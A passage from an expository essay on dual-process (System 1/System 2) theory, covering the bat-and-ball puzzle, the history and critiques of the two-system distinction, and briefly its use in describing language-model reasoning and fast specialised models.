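# System 1 and System 2: Is the Distinction Useful in Developmental Psychology and AI?

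## Two systems of thinking and what the distinction claims

Dual-process theories in psychology explain behaviour by two kinds of thinking, popularly called System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast, automatic and low in effort, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful. Psychologists who study reasoning developed the idea largely to explain why intelligent adults make predictable mistakes on fairly simple problems. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, lists later applications to morality, religious belief, medical diagnosis, creativity and "machine thinking", along with policy advice on carbon emissions and the coronavirus pandemic. Developmental psychologists use the distinction to describe how children's thinking changes with age, and engineers use it to describe AI systems and sometimes to design them. Whether it is useful in either field depends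 on what it claims, and people who use the same two labels often mean quite different things by them.

### The bat-and-ball problem

The best-known illustration is a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The task is to work out the price of the ball.

For most people the answer "10 cents" comes to mind at once, and it is wrong. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. To get the right answer, call the price of the ball *b*. The bat then costs *b* + 1.00, and the two prices add up to 1.10:

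*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10
2*b* = 0.10
*b* = 0.05

So the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

Why 10 cents? The sum $1.10 falls apart into a dollar and ten cents with no work at all, and the puzzle mentions a dollar. Someone who reads "costs $1.00 more than the ball" as "costs $1.00" has swapped the question for an easier one, and 10 cents is the correct answer to the easier one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the decision researcher Shane Frederick call this kind of swap attribute substitution. Their 2002 article on it was the first to discuss the puzzle, according to *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*. A variant of the puzzle fits this account. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, reports that people do much better when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than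 the bagel. The same misreading would now require them to take 13 from 37, which nobody does without noticing. (The bagel costs 12 cents.)

Frederick also had evidence that the wrong answer tends to come first. In the margins of the answer sheets, people had often crossed out 10 cents next to 5 cents, and never the other way round. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, presumably because they had been tempted by the wrong answer themselves. This shows that some solvers thought of 10 cents before reaching 5, but not that all of them did. Kahneman, whose 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made the two systems famous, considers it safe to assume that they all did, and experiments that put people under time pressure test that assumption.

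The error is common even among strong students. Frederick put the puzzle into a three-question Cognitive Reflection Test and gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. A third of them got no question right and 17 percent got all three. Kahneman reports that more than half of the students at Harvard, MIT and Princeton answered 10 cents, and more than 80 percent at less selective universities. (Frederick's own table is a little kinder to MIT. Of the 61 people he tested there, 48 percent solved all three problems, so at most 52 percent can have missed this one.)

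### Where the labels came from

The idea that people think in two ways goes back at least to antiquity. The modern theories come from laboratory work in the 1970s, and psychologists reached them through separate lines of research.

Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans came to the distinction through logic puzzles. In Wason's four-card task, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, D, 3 and 7. Participants must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a card with an A and something other than a 3 can break the rule. Few people get this right, and most pick A alone or A and 3, the cards named in the rule. In *In two minds* (2003), Evans describes a check that they are merely matching. If the rule becomes "if there is an A, then there is *not* a 3", people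 still tend to choose A and 3, which is now correct. Wason and Evans noticed in 1975 that participants never gave matching as their reason, but explained their choices by the logic of the task. As Evans recounts in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (2008), the two concluded that participants were consciously justifying choices that had unconscious causes. In *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes* (2016), Evans credits this work of Wason's with the first dual-process theory of reasoning.

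Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin studied attention. Their participants memorised up to four characters, then looked for any of them in a series of 20 brief displays. In one condition the targets were always of one kind, such as digits among consonants. In the other, a letter that was a target on one trial could be a distractor on the next. People did worse in the second condition as they had more characters to remember and more to inspect, but in the first the load made almost no difference. Schneider and Shiffrin called the laborious processing controlled search and the easy processing automatic detection.

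In *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) then watched controlled processing become automatic. They gave four new participants two fixed sets of consonants, one to look for and one to ignore. Over 1,500 trials, the participants went from detecting just over half of the targets to about 90 percent. They reported rehearsing the letters with effort for roughly the first 600 trials, then gradually stopped. Practice had made the response automatic, and the participants could not simply switch it off when the experimenters swapped the two sets after 2,100 trials. Performance fell below its starting level, and the participants needed about 2,100 more trials to get back to 90 percent, which had first taken them 900.

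By the 1990s there were many such theories, and Steven Sloman's has been one of the most influential. *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (Sloman, 1996) distinguished an associative system, which works by similarity and by what tends to occur together, from a rule-based system, which operates on symbols. It argued that the two can produce different answers to the same problem at the same time. Other writers proposed their own pairs, such as heuristic and analytic, experiential and rational, and reflexive and reflective. Evans's 2008 review has a table with 14 rows of them.

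Keith Stanovich introduced the terms "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999 because he wanted generic names that favoured no particular theory, and he and Richard West developed them further in 2000. The names became popular, but Stanovich and Evans both came to regret them. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) explain that the word "system" suggests the mind contains exactly two mechanisms, which is more than most theorists want to claim. They returned to the older terms, Type 1 and Type 2 processing.

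Kahneman kept the system labels, but in *Of 2 Minds*, the *Scientific American* reprint of his book's first chapter, he calls the two systems "fictitious characters" and says that neither is located in any one part of the brain. "The butler steals the petty cash" explains why the cash is missing, but "System 2 calculates products" doesn't explain how anyone multiplies. He intends the second sentence only as shorthand for the facts that mental arithmetic is voluntary, takes effort, widens the pupils, and should not be done while turning left into traffic. He uses the characters because people follow a story about agents more easily than a list of properties.

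### The list of properties

Textbooks usually present the distinction as two columns of features. The list below follows Evans and Stanovich, who also sort the features by how important each is to the distinction.

| Status | System 1 (Type 1) | System 2 (Type 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | Does not need working memory | Needs working memory |
| Defining | Autonomous | Cognitive decoupling, mental simulation |
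| Typical | Fast | Slow |
| Typical | High capacity | Limited capacity |
| Typical | Parallel | Serial |
| Typical | Nonconscious | Conscious |
| Typical | Biased answers | Correct answers by the usual norms |
| Typical | Tied to context | Abstract |
| Typical | Automatic | Controlled |
| Typical | Associative | Rule-based |
| Typical | Decides from experience | Decides by weighing consequences |
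| Typical | Unrelated to cognitive ability | Related to cognitive ability |
| Added by two-system theories | Evolved early, similar to animal cognition | Evolved late, distinctively human |
| Added by two-system theories | Implicit knowledge, basic emotions | Explicit knowledge, complex emotions |

Two of the defining features are autonomy and cognitive decoupling. A process is autonomous if it runs whenever its trigger appears, whether or not the person wants it to. For example, a literate adult who sees a word in a familiar language reads it without choosing to. Cognitive decoupling is the ability to keep a supposition separate from one's beliefs, as when someone supposes that the ball costs 10 cents and works out that the bat and ball would then cost $1.20 together.

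Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information for a few seconds. To solve Kahneman's example of 17 × 24, a person can multiply 17 by 20, hold 340 in mind while multiplying 17 by 4, and add the resulting 68 to reach 408. In the model that Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974, which Evans takes as his reference point, working memory has some control functions as well as storage. People with more working memory capacity tend to score higher on intelligence tests.

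Executive function is the broader term for the abilities that people use to control their own thought and action, such as focusing, switching between tasks and holding back a response, which psychologists call inhibition. In a well-known test of inhibition, Walter Mischel offered children one cookie now or two if they waited 15 minutes alone in a room with the single cookie in view. In Kahneman's account, about half of the four-year-olds managed to wait, mostly by keeping their attention off the cookie. On the bat-and-ball problem, the response to hold back is "10 cents".

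Both types of processing can produce right and wrong answers. Evans and Stanovich call it a persistent fallacy that Type 1 processing causes all the errors and Type 2 processing all the correct answers. A chess master's first idea is usually a good one, and people can reason slowly and carefully to a wrong conclusion. Whole tasks don't belong in one column either, because the type of processing depends on the person's skill. Kahneman lists reading words on a billboard as a System 1 activity, along with finding a strong chess move if you are a master. But reading is hard work for a six-year-old, as is finding a strong move for a novice. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants moved from one column to the other on a single task in a few weeks of practice. This matters a good deal for any developmental use of the distinction, since children are beginners at nearly everything.

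### How the two kinds of thinking fit together

Most accounts of errors like "10 cents" rely on what Evans called a default-interventionist arrangement, in which fast processing supplies a default answer and slow processing may or may not intervene. In Kahneman's version, System 2 usually runs with little effort, and people accept most of what occurs to them with little or no change. They make more effort when no answer occurs to them (as with 17 × 24), when something surprises them, or when they notice they are about to make a mistake.

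On this account, "10 cents" comes to mind first in the bat-and-ball problem, and the person then either accepts it or checks it. The check takes a few seconds, because a dollar minus ten cents is 90 cents and the difference should be a dollar. People who notice this usually find the right answer. Evans and Stanovich give some reasons why people differ in whether they check. One is how right the first answer feels. People who are confident in it spend less time rethinking it, even on problems where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Another is a person's general disposition to question intuitions.

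In Sloman's theory, which Evans calls parallel-competitive, both kinds of processing start together, each produces an answer, and the person has to resolve any conflict. The two types of theory explain the answer of 10 cents differently. On the default-interventionist account, slow processing may never have started, so the person may not suspect a problem. On the parallel-competitive account, the correct reasoning was under way but lost to the fast answer. The distinction is less clear in practice. Evans and Stanovich count Kahneman and Frederick as default-interventionists, yet Evans's 2003 review quotes the same pair as assuming that the two systems can be active concurrently and compete for control of the response.

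### Three claims of rising strength

The claim that there are two systems of thinking could mean any of three things.

The weakest claim, the effort claim, is that some thinking takes more effort than other thinking. Hardly anyone disputes it. People's pupils widen and their hearts speed up when they work on 17 × 24, but not when they work on 2 + 2. Even critics who want a single-process theory accept that intuition and deliberation both exist. As De Neys points out, they disagree with dual-process theorists over whether the difference is one of degree or of kind.

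The bundling claim adds that the properties in the table occur together in two groups, so fast thinking can also be expected to be unconscious, associative, undemanding of working memory and so on down the column. The effort claim does not imply this, because thinking could vary smoothly in effort while speed, awareness and rule-following each varied independently. Researchers disagree about whether the properties do go together, and Evans and Stanovich concede that several of them often do not.

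The mechanism claim, that two distinct mechanisms produce the two bundles, is the strongest. In 2003, Evans wrote of two quite separate cognitive systems with distinct evolutionary histories, although he already described System 1 as a set of subsystems. By 2008 he thought it almost certain that System 1 is not one system with one evolutionary past, since it would have to include vision, language and simple conditioning. System 2 remained fairly solid because it has a single identifiable resource behind it. He remarked that a sceptic might conclude that there is "one conscious working memory system and everything else."

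Evans and Stanovich's 2013 position does not fit neatly on this ladder. They accept a version of the mechanism claim, that there are two qualitatively different types of process, but drop most of the bundling claim. They treat only the rows of the two-column table about working memory, autonomy and decoupling as essential. Evidence that slow thinking is sometimes unconscious therefore contradicts the table but not their theory.

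Popular accounts tend to treat evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a stronger one. The bat-and-ball results show that many people answer before they have checked, but they don't show that people have two systems, because a single reasoning process that some people stop early and others let run would give the same results. *Scientific American* introduced Kahneman's chapter as being about two systems that the brain uses to process information, a few pages before Kahneman warns that they "are not systems in the standard sense".

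### What "useful" could mean

For a psychologist, the distinction is useful if it explains behaviour and predicts who will fail a problem and under what conditions. It makes several predictions that could turn out false. If a problem needs System 2, people should do worse on it when they have less working memory or have to remember a string of digits at the same time. Young children should do badly on it and improve as their working memory and executive function grow, while performance on tasks that need only System 1 should change much less with age.

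Attributing an answer to System 2 explains it only if there is evidence of slow processing besides the answer itself. Suppose a ten-year-old solves a problem that a six-year-old gets wrong, and a psychologist says that the ten-year-old used System 2. If the only sign of System 2 is the correct answer, the psychologist has merely restated the difference between the children. Separate evidence could be that the ten-year-old also fails when the experimenter occupies her working memory with another task.

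Engineers can apply a simpler test. The distinction is useful if systems built on it work better than the alternatives, for example by being more accurate with the same amount of computation or equally accurate with less. Much of the current engineering discussion is about language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). They write by repeating that prediction, each time with everything written so far as input. Given the bat-and-ball problem, a model can answer immediately, or it can first write out the equation and the intermediate steps. This intermediate text is called the chain of thought, and developers train reasoning models to produce a long one before they answer. Reasoning effort is the amount of computation a model uses on a question before it answers, and the user, the developer or the model itself may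 set it.

Engineers disagree about which AI systems count as System 1 and which as System 2. Many treat a language model's immediate answer as its System 1 and its chain of thought as its System 2. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a practitioner's guide, Roitman (2026) classes all language models as slow because they write one token after another. He reserves "System 1" for small specialised models that turn an input into a decision in one pass or a few, such as whether an email is spam or which tool a program should call next. He estimates that these models typically respond in 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a language model, and that a language model can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision. He notes that the gap depends heavily on model size and hardware.

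That estimate doesn't depend on how human minds work. Roitman's fast models would be just as useful if psychologists abandoned dual-process theory. Even a correct theory of human reasoning might not help an engineer build anything. To credit the distinction itself with an engineering success, one would want to compare a machine with separate fast and slow parts to a single model that has the same computing budget and uses more of it on harder questions.

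## Conceptual arguments about whether the paired properties go together

Critics attack the bundling claim more than the other two, partly because they can do so without running experiments. If the properties in each column go together, then an unconscious process should also be effortless, unintended and hard to stop. Processes that break this pattern are easy to find, and the critics conclude that a division into two is too coarse to describe how people think. The main defenders of the distinction have responded by dropping most of the properties from the list, but a theory with so few properties may not be able to explain much.

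### Four meanings of "automatic"

Psychologists long called processes automatic or controlled as if this were a single property. In 1994 the social psychologist John Bargh split it into four:

- Awareness: does the process run without the person being conscious of it?
- Intention: does it start without the person having a goal to start it?
- Efficiency: does it still run when the person's mind is busy with something else?
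- Control: does it carry on even when the person wants to change or stop it?

Keith Stanovich made a similar point about reading in 1990. Evans and Stanovich recall that earlier theories had not separated the questions of whether a skilled reader can avoid reading a word, whether reading it uses mental resources, and whether it takes conscious attention.

If each of Bargh's four questions is answered yes or no, there are 16 possible combinations. A strict two-type theory predicts that every process fits one of two, yes to everything (System 1) or no to everything (System 2). Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer made the same calculation in 2011 with six paired properties, which gives 64 combinations. The ten "typical" rows of Evans and Stanovich's table would give 1,024.

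These numbers alone don't undermine the distinction. An animal with both feathers and gills is conceivable too, but biologists don't count that against their categories. The question is whether real mental processes combine properties from both systems.

### Mixed cases

Some processes clearly combine System 1 properties with System 2 properties. An experienced driver on a familiar road steers and brakes without attending to either, and can hold a conversation meanwhile, so the driving is efficient and mostly unconscious. But the driver set out on purpose and can pull over at any time, so the driving is also intentional and controllable. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) make the same point about typing in *The Mythical Number Two*. Skilled typists don't monitor their fingers, but they type only when they intend to.

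The Stroop task shows a different mixture of properties. People have to name the ink colour of printed colour words. When the word "red" appears in green ink, they are slow to say "green" because they also read the word. This reading is unintended, takes little effort and is very hard to prevent. But it isn't unconscious, since people see the word and could repeat it.

Melnikoff and Bargh argue that even "10 cents" is a mixed case. People can't choose what first comes to mind when they read the bat-and-ball problem, and no experimenter has found a way to make them think of 8 cents or 13 cents instead. But the answer occurs only to people who are trying to solve the problem. Amos Tversky and Kahneman found that people think more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter. (The reverse is true, but words that begin with K are easier to recall.) Here too, people search their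 memory for K words only when they have a reason to. So two textbook examples of System 1 begin with an intention, which is supposed to be a System 2 property.

| Process | Unaware? | Unintended? | Efficient? | Uncontrollable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict System 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strict System 2 | No | No | No | No |
| Skilled driving | Mostly | No | Yes | No |
| Reading the word in the Stroop task | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
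| Thinking of "10 cents" | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |

The entries are debatable, since driving is efficient on an empty road but not during a left turn into traffic. Some of the critics' examples are also weaker than others. Kaj Sotala's essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* relays their claim that unconscious learning can be inefficient, because people sometimes learn a task slowly by practice when a verbal rule would have taught it quickly. But that example concerns how long learning takes, while Bargh was asking how much of a person's mental capacity it uses.

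The "10 cents" entry depends on what counts as the process. People intend to answer the question but not to swap it for an easier one, so a defender can say that only the swap belongs to System 1. Nadurak (2021), in *Dual-Process Theory as a Theory of the Classification of Information Processing Acts*, generalizes this reply by proposing that psychologists classify single acts, in which a person connects two pieces of information, and keep each act separate from whatever set it off. An experienced doctor may think "drugs of this class have many side effects" without trying, then work out with some effort that a new drug belongs to the class. The whole inference is both automatic and controlled, but neither act is both. This removes many of the contradictions. However, most answers come from a mixture of the two systems, so nobody can ask any longer whether an answer came from System 1 or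 System 2, which is what most users of the distinction wanted to know.

How much do the mixed cases prove? They refute the strict theory, but a looser one survives them. Suppose that there really are two types, and that each of Bargh's four properties matches a process's type nine times in ten, independently of the others. The share of processes with all four properties from the same column would then be

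0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.66

so a third of all processes would be mixed even though the types were real and the properties strongly correlated. If there were no types, and each property were a separate coin toss, the share would be 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125, and seven processes in eight would be mixed. A critic can collect plenty of examples in either world. To tell the two apart one would have to count, and it is hard to see how, because there is no agreed list of mental processes to sample from.

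### What would count as two systems

Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul asked in 2009 what a theorist would have to show to claim that there are two systems. Evans and Stanovich quote passages that include two of their requirements. The paired properties would have to be real dichotomies, because a property that varies by degrees doesn't separate things into two kinds. The dichotomies would also have to go together, so Keren and Schul wondered whether they are "uniquely and perfectly correlated". Keren later raised the problem of degrees in a question that Nadurak quotes, "where is the cutting line that separates the two systems?" Speed, for example, varies continuously, with some answers taking half a second, others a minute, and others any time in between.

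Evans and Stanovich reply that no theory in psychology could meet the demand for perfect correlation and that the critics never name a theorist who accepts it. They answer the objection about degrees by distinguishing types of processing from modes. Someone can work through an equation carefully or casually, and people differ by degrees in how much they enjoy hard thinking, but all of that is variation within Type 2, so a continuum of styles is compatible with a sharp line between the types. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the sharp line exists. To show that, Evans and Stanovich still need some property that is either present or absent.

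Steven Sloman proposed a different test. If a person can believe two contradictory answers at once, then two processes must have produced them. Evans and Stanovich don't accept that dual-process theories need this, and on their account the slow process often starts late or not at all. The philosopher Joshua Mugg, who thinks there is only one reasoning system, concedes in *How Many Minds Do We Need?* (2015) that simultaneous contradictory beliefs from two trains of reasoning would refute a one-system theory, but argues that there is no evidence of them. Such evidence would be hard to get, because a person can feel drawn to an answer without believing it. Someone who knows that the ball costs 5 cents may still feel drawn to 10, just as two lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after one has measured them.

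Evans and Stanovich cite brain-imaging studies in which people judged arguments whose logic conflicted with their beliefs. When people followed the logic, regions of the right prefrontal cortex associated with executive control were active, and when they followed their beliefs, other areas were. This is some evidence against a single mechanism that merely works harder on some problems, but it isn't evidence for exactly two mechanisms. Evans himself wrote in 2012, in a passage that Sotala quotes, that different reasoning tasks use so many different brain regions that there is not even a single Type 2 system.

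### Whether both kinds of thinking follow rules

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer went further than Keren and Schul by proposing a replacement for the two-system distinction. They argued that intuitive and deliberate judgments both consist of applying rules, sometimes the same rules, so there is no need for two kinds of process. One account they criticized was the standard explanation of belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable.

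For example, if no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, does it follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes? It does not. The premises imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, and say nothing about addictive things other than cigarettes. But the conclusion is true, and most people accept the argument. Evans and Stanovich reproduce the acceptance rates from three experiments that Evans published with colleagues in 1983:

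| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

On average, validity raised acceptance of a conclusion by 32 percentage points and believability raised it by 47. Dual-process theorists interpreted this as deliberate reasoning competing with intuition. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer attributed it to two rules that gave different answers, and thought that invoking two processes merely redescribed the data.

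They were right about these figures, as Evans and Stanovich acknowledge. A conflict between belief and logic shows that two things influence the answer, but it doesn't show that two processes produce it. The case for two processes has to rest on other evidence, mainly experiments that limit people's time or memory.

The general argument about rules is much weaker. Any automatic process that a programmer can simulate follows rules in some sense, so it isn't surprising that intuition does, and two different mechanisms can both follow rules. Evans and Stanovich conclude that the point has no bearing on the number of mechanisms, which seems correct. It does create a problem for them, though, because the table contrasts "associative" with "rule-based", and that row should be removed if rule-following doesn't distinguish the columns.

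### When a process runs and what it does

Bargh's four questions all concern the circumstances in which a process runs, not how it turns a question into an answer. Social psychologists who study dual-process theories call the circumstances operating conditions and the workings operating principles, and they complain that researchers often mistake one for the other. For example, a researcher may think she has explained a judgment by showing that it is fast, unintended and effortless, but she has only identified the conditions under which it occurs.

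The bat-and-ball problem shows the difference between operating conditions and operating principles. Calling "10 cents" a System 1 answer means that it comes quickly and without effort, which describes operating conditions. Attribute substitution, in which people swap the question for an easier one, is an operating principle. Only the principle gives a reason to expect people to do better on Frederick's banana-and-bagel version, because the System 1 label would fit equally well if they did just as badly.

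Even if a count showed that Bargh's four properties always go together, a single mechanism could still operate in both sets of conditions. A person who thinks "four" on glancing at 2 + 2 and a person who says "four" because a teacher asked may both be retrieving the same memorised fact. A theorist who wants two mechanisms has to say what each one does and then predict the conditions under which each runs, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong. Sloman's contrast between association and rules was an attempt to do this, which is one reason the vagueness of "rule" weakens dual-process theory.

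### The 2018 exchange

In April 2018, Melnikoff and Bargh argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that psychologists should abandon the two-type scheme. They gave three reasons: nobody had shown that awareness, intention, efficiency and control correlate with one another, there was good reason to think that they don't, and the properties themselves are incoherent. To illustrate the incoherence, they pointed out that when an unnoticed cue influences a decision, the person is aware of the decision but not of the influence, so the process is both conscious and unconscious.

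The complaint about missing evidence is the strongest of the three. People who claim that four properties go together ought to be able to show that they are correlated. The claim that there is no correlation at all is much bolder, and examples like typing can't support it, since a third of processes could have mixed properties even if the correlations were strong. The charge of incoherence seems to call for better questions. A psychologist can ask separately whether a person is aware of the decision and whether she is aware of what influenced it, and both questions have answers.

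Five dual-process theorists, including Evans and Stanovich, replied in the August issue with *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, 2018). They argued that it doesn't matter whether the properties correlate, because a dual-process theory can rest on a single dichotomy. Evans and Stanovich had already argued in 2013 against assuming that the rest of the listed properties go together. On this view, Melnikoff and Bargh had refuted a theory that no current theorist holds.

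The logical point is right, since a single property is enough to sort things into two groups, but it is less successful as a defence of how people actually use the distinction. *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh's reply in the same issue, notes that Pennycook and colleagues acknowledged that researchers, public policy experts and some dual-process theorists assume the properties go together. It also quotes the five theorists' own publications, including one that De Neys co-wrote in 2017, which describes Type 1 processing as fast, autonomous, unconscious and independent of working memory.

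Some of these quotations are less embarrassing than Melnikoff and Bargh suggest. It isn't inconsistent to write that autonomous processes "tend to be" rapid, as Evans and Stanovich did, while denying that they must be. But on the question of whether the old view is outdated, later events have favoured the critics. Güss and Powell (2026), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, compared the many paired labels that writers have used, including Kant's two kinds of knowledge and Freud's conscious and unconscious, and concluded that they are at core very similar. Part of their evidence came from BERT, a language model that can measure how alike two texts are in meaning. They gave it their own paraphrases of each definition. At best such a comparison shows that psychologists describe the two kinds of thinking in similar words, which is a different matter from whether the properties occur together in people's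 heads. (Kant's distinction was about whether knowledge depends on experience, and has little to do with speed or effort.)

Melnikoff and Bargh's other, more fundamental argument is that a theory has to make predictions. If the defining feature of Type 2 processing need not correlate with effort, speed, control, awareness, error or anything else, then knowing that a process is Type 2 lets us predict nothing else about it, and the term is a label rather than a theory.

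This holds as a conditional statement, but Pennycook and colleagues had said only that the correlations are not required, and Evans and Stanovich expect some. The argument does show that dual-process theorists can't treat correlation as irrelevant. A definition may need only one feature, but it is useful only if other features tend to accompany that one. The theorists therefore still need to provide evidence of correlation, though for fewer properties than Melnikoff and Bargh demanded, and to say which properties those are.

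### Whether the defining features are enough

*Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2012) had already argued that autonomy defines Type 1 and that cognitive decoupling is the key feature of Type 2. Evans preferred to define Type 2 by its use of working memory. In 2013, Evans and Stanovich jointly called the two definitions compatible, because people with more working memory also tend to score higher on the intelligence tests that Stanovich associates with decoupling. This is an awkward way to escape the alignment problem, because the definition then relies on a correlation between two properties. Working memory can also be used without decoupling. Someone who repeats a phone number under her breath until she has dialled it is using working memory without the supposing that decoupling involves.

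If the defining feature of System 2 is its use of working memory, some of the other properties traditionally attributed to it follow. Working memory holds only a few items, so thinking that depends on it has limited capacity and must go step by step, which makes it slow. People with more working memory will do better at such thinking. But limited capacity doesn't imply that the thinking is abstract, follows rules, or produces right answers. It also doesn't imply exclusivity, the assumption that some answers can be reached only by deliberation. Experiments under time pressure can test that assumption.

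Evans and Stanovich have a more careful account of why deliberation and correct answers often go together. They call an environment benign if it contains familiar, reliable cues, and hostile if the cues mislead or if other people exploit them, as advertisers and supermarket designers do. Intuition does well in benign environments and badly in hostile ones, and psychologists' puzzles are mostly hostile. The account predicts that the correlation between intelligence and correct answers should vanish in benign environments. Wason's four-card task provides some support, since more intelligent people no longer do much better than others when the task has realistic content that hints at the solution. This account is much better than a list of properties because it predicts when the properties won't go together.

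It is less clear that working memory use provides Keren's dividing line. Nadurak reviews the doubts. Keren objects that all processes use working memory to some extent, so its use is a matter of degree. Valerie Thompson, who co-wrote the 2018 letter, and Ian Newman have argued that even an intuitive answer needs at least minimal endorsement from working memory before a person can give it. Evans and Stanovich themselves say that Type 1 processes make "minimal demands" on working memory, rather than none.

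Autonomy may be a better defining feature of Type 1, since a process either runs when its trigger appears or it does not. But this definition makes Type 1 very broad. Evans later worried that it includes ordinary vision, and proposed adding a feeling of rightness to the definition. Thompson considered defining Type 2 as everything the person controls, but rejected the idea because deliberation can start automatically. Nadurak responds that starting an act is different from performing it, and defines Type 2 acts as those that are consciously controlled. He compares this division to that of animals into vertebrates and invertebrates, where one group has a feature and the other lacks it.

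The comparison with vertebrates and invertebrates is apt, though not entirely in the way he intends. "Vertebrate" is a useful category because animals with a backbone share many other features, such as an internal skeleton and a particular plan for the nervous system. "Invertebrate" covers beetles, jellyfish and octopuses, and we can infer almost nothing about an animal from the label except that it lacks a backbone. Type 1 is similarly broad. Evans and Stanovich include in it emotional regulation, specialised modules that evolution may have shaped, unconscious learning, and skills that have become automatic through practice, and they say that these have autonomy in common and perhaps little else. Type 2 might therefore be a real kind, with Type 1 as a name for everything else.

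Mugg (2016), in *The dual-process turn*, argues that a single defining distinction doesn't explain the experimental results that dual-process theory was invented to explain. Its defenders therefore end up relying on the rest of the list of paired properties, which he calls the "Standard Menu", while officially rejecting it. To keep the explanations, they again have to defend the claim that these properties go together.

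Dual-process explanations of the bat-and-ball error rely on speed, awareness and ability, which are all on the list of mere correlates. On this account, the wrong answer comes first because Type 1 processes are fast. People don't notice the error because they are unaware of how the answer arose, or because it feels right. People who score well on intelligence tests make the mistake less often because Type 2 processing is related to cognitive ability. Evans and Stanovich can explain part of this, since slowness and the link with ability follow from Type 2's reliance on a small store. The feeling of rightness does not follow from it, which is perhaps why Evans wanted to add that feeling. Mugg's objection therefore succeeds against a theory with one bare defining feature, but only partly against one that derives further properties from the feature and tests them.

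His own alternative is a single reasoning system like a sound engineer's mixing board, with a separate switch or slider for each pair of properties. A person can reason consciously or unconsciously, automatically or under control, and can change the settings partway through a problem. This account easily explains the mixed cases, but because it allows every combination of settings, it gives no reason to expect one rather than another. If a heavy memory load reliably makes people answer by intuition, then some of the properties are linked, and a one-system theorist has to explain why.

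### Deliberation as a chain of automatic steps

Sotala offers another way to accept the mixed cases and still explain why deliberation feels different. Drawing on the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's account of how people do complex arithmetic, Sotala argues that slow thinking consists largely of fast thinking, with working memory holding the pieces together. To work out 17 × 24, someone might first notice that 10 × 24 is 240, which takes hardly more effort than 2 + 2. She has to remember both the 240 and the original problem, or she will not know that 7 × 24 is still to come. She splits that into 7 × 20 = 140 and 7 × 4 = 28, which most adults know or can see at once, then adds them to get 168 and adds 240 to get 408. Each step is automatic or nearly so. The slow and effortful part is keeping the intermediate results and using the right one in the next step.

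The same description fits the check that rules out "10 cents". The person holds the answer in mind, works out what the pair would cost, and sees that the total is wrong. No step needs a special kind of reasoning. The person who answers "10 cents" doesn't keep the number in mind long enough to put it back into the problem.

Sotala applies the idea to the first ten examples of System 2 activities in Kahneman's book. A reader counting the letter *a* on a page recognises each *a* automatically and keeps the running total in working memory. Someone walking faster than is natural keeps the intended speed in mind and lets an automatic comparison correct the pace. Most of the ten can be broken down this way fairly easily, although Sotala is unsure what happens when someone searches memory to identify a surprising sound. The analysis relies on introspection and reinterpretation, not experiments, and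 a patient reader could probably break down almost any activity into small automatic steps after the fact.

Still, the account explains several things that the two-column table does not. It explains the mixed cases, since a chain can have a deliberate start and automatic links. It also explains why practice turns controlled processing into automatic processing, as Shiffrin and Schneider found, because a sequence that once needed working memory at every step becomes a single step. And it gives no reason to expect deliberation to be unbiased. Someone could hold a bad rule in working memory, such as "whenever 4 comes to mind as the answer to 2 + 2, say 5", and apply it slowly, consciously and carefully.

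The account leaves open how the next step gets chosen. Sotala allows that some parts of the mind may be dedicated to this work, including the store itself and rules for using its contents, but thinks the rules act mostly by triggering automatic processes. Similarly, in a 2012 chapter that Sotala quotes, Evans described Type 2 systems as "ad hoc committees" formed for a particular problem, and argued that some rapid, preconscious process must assemble the committee. If so, there is no separate deliberator that decides when to overrule the automatic processes.

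Sotala presents this account as a consequence of Evans and Stanovich's definition, and the two are compatible. A one-system theorist could also accept nearly all of the account, because it has a single population of processes and one small store. The only remaining disagreement about the number of systems would be whether the store and its rules deserve to be called a second kind of thinking, which is a less interesting question than how they work.

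The account also changes how to interpret a failure. A six-year-old who can't work out 17 × 24 may not have the working memory to hold 240 while she does the rest, which is a System 2 limitation in the ordinary sense. Or she may be missing an automatic link, such as 7 × 4 = 28, and have to count it out, which uses up the working memory she needed for the 240. In either case she would look slow and effortful, and she would do worse if the experimenter gave her digits to remember. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter would have to test the links separately, by asking for 7 × 4 on its own.

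## Experiments that limit adults' time and attention

Experimenters can test one of the disputed links directly. If an answer needs deliberation, and deliberation needs time and working memory, then people who are short of either should rarely give that answer. Experimenters limit time with a deadline and working memory with a load, such as a pattern of dots that people must remember while they solve the problem.

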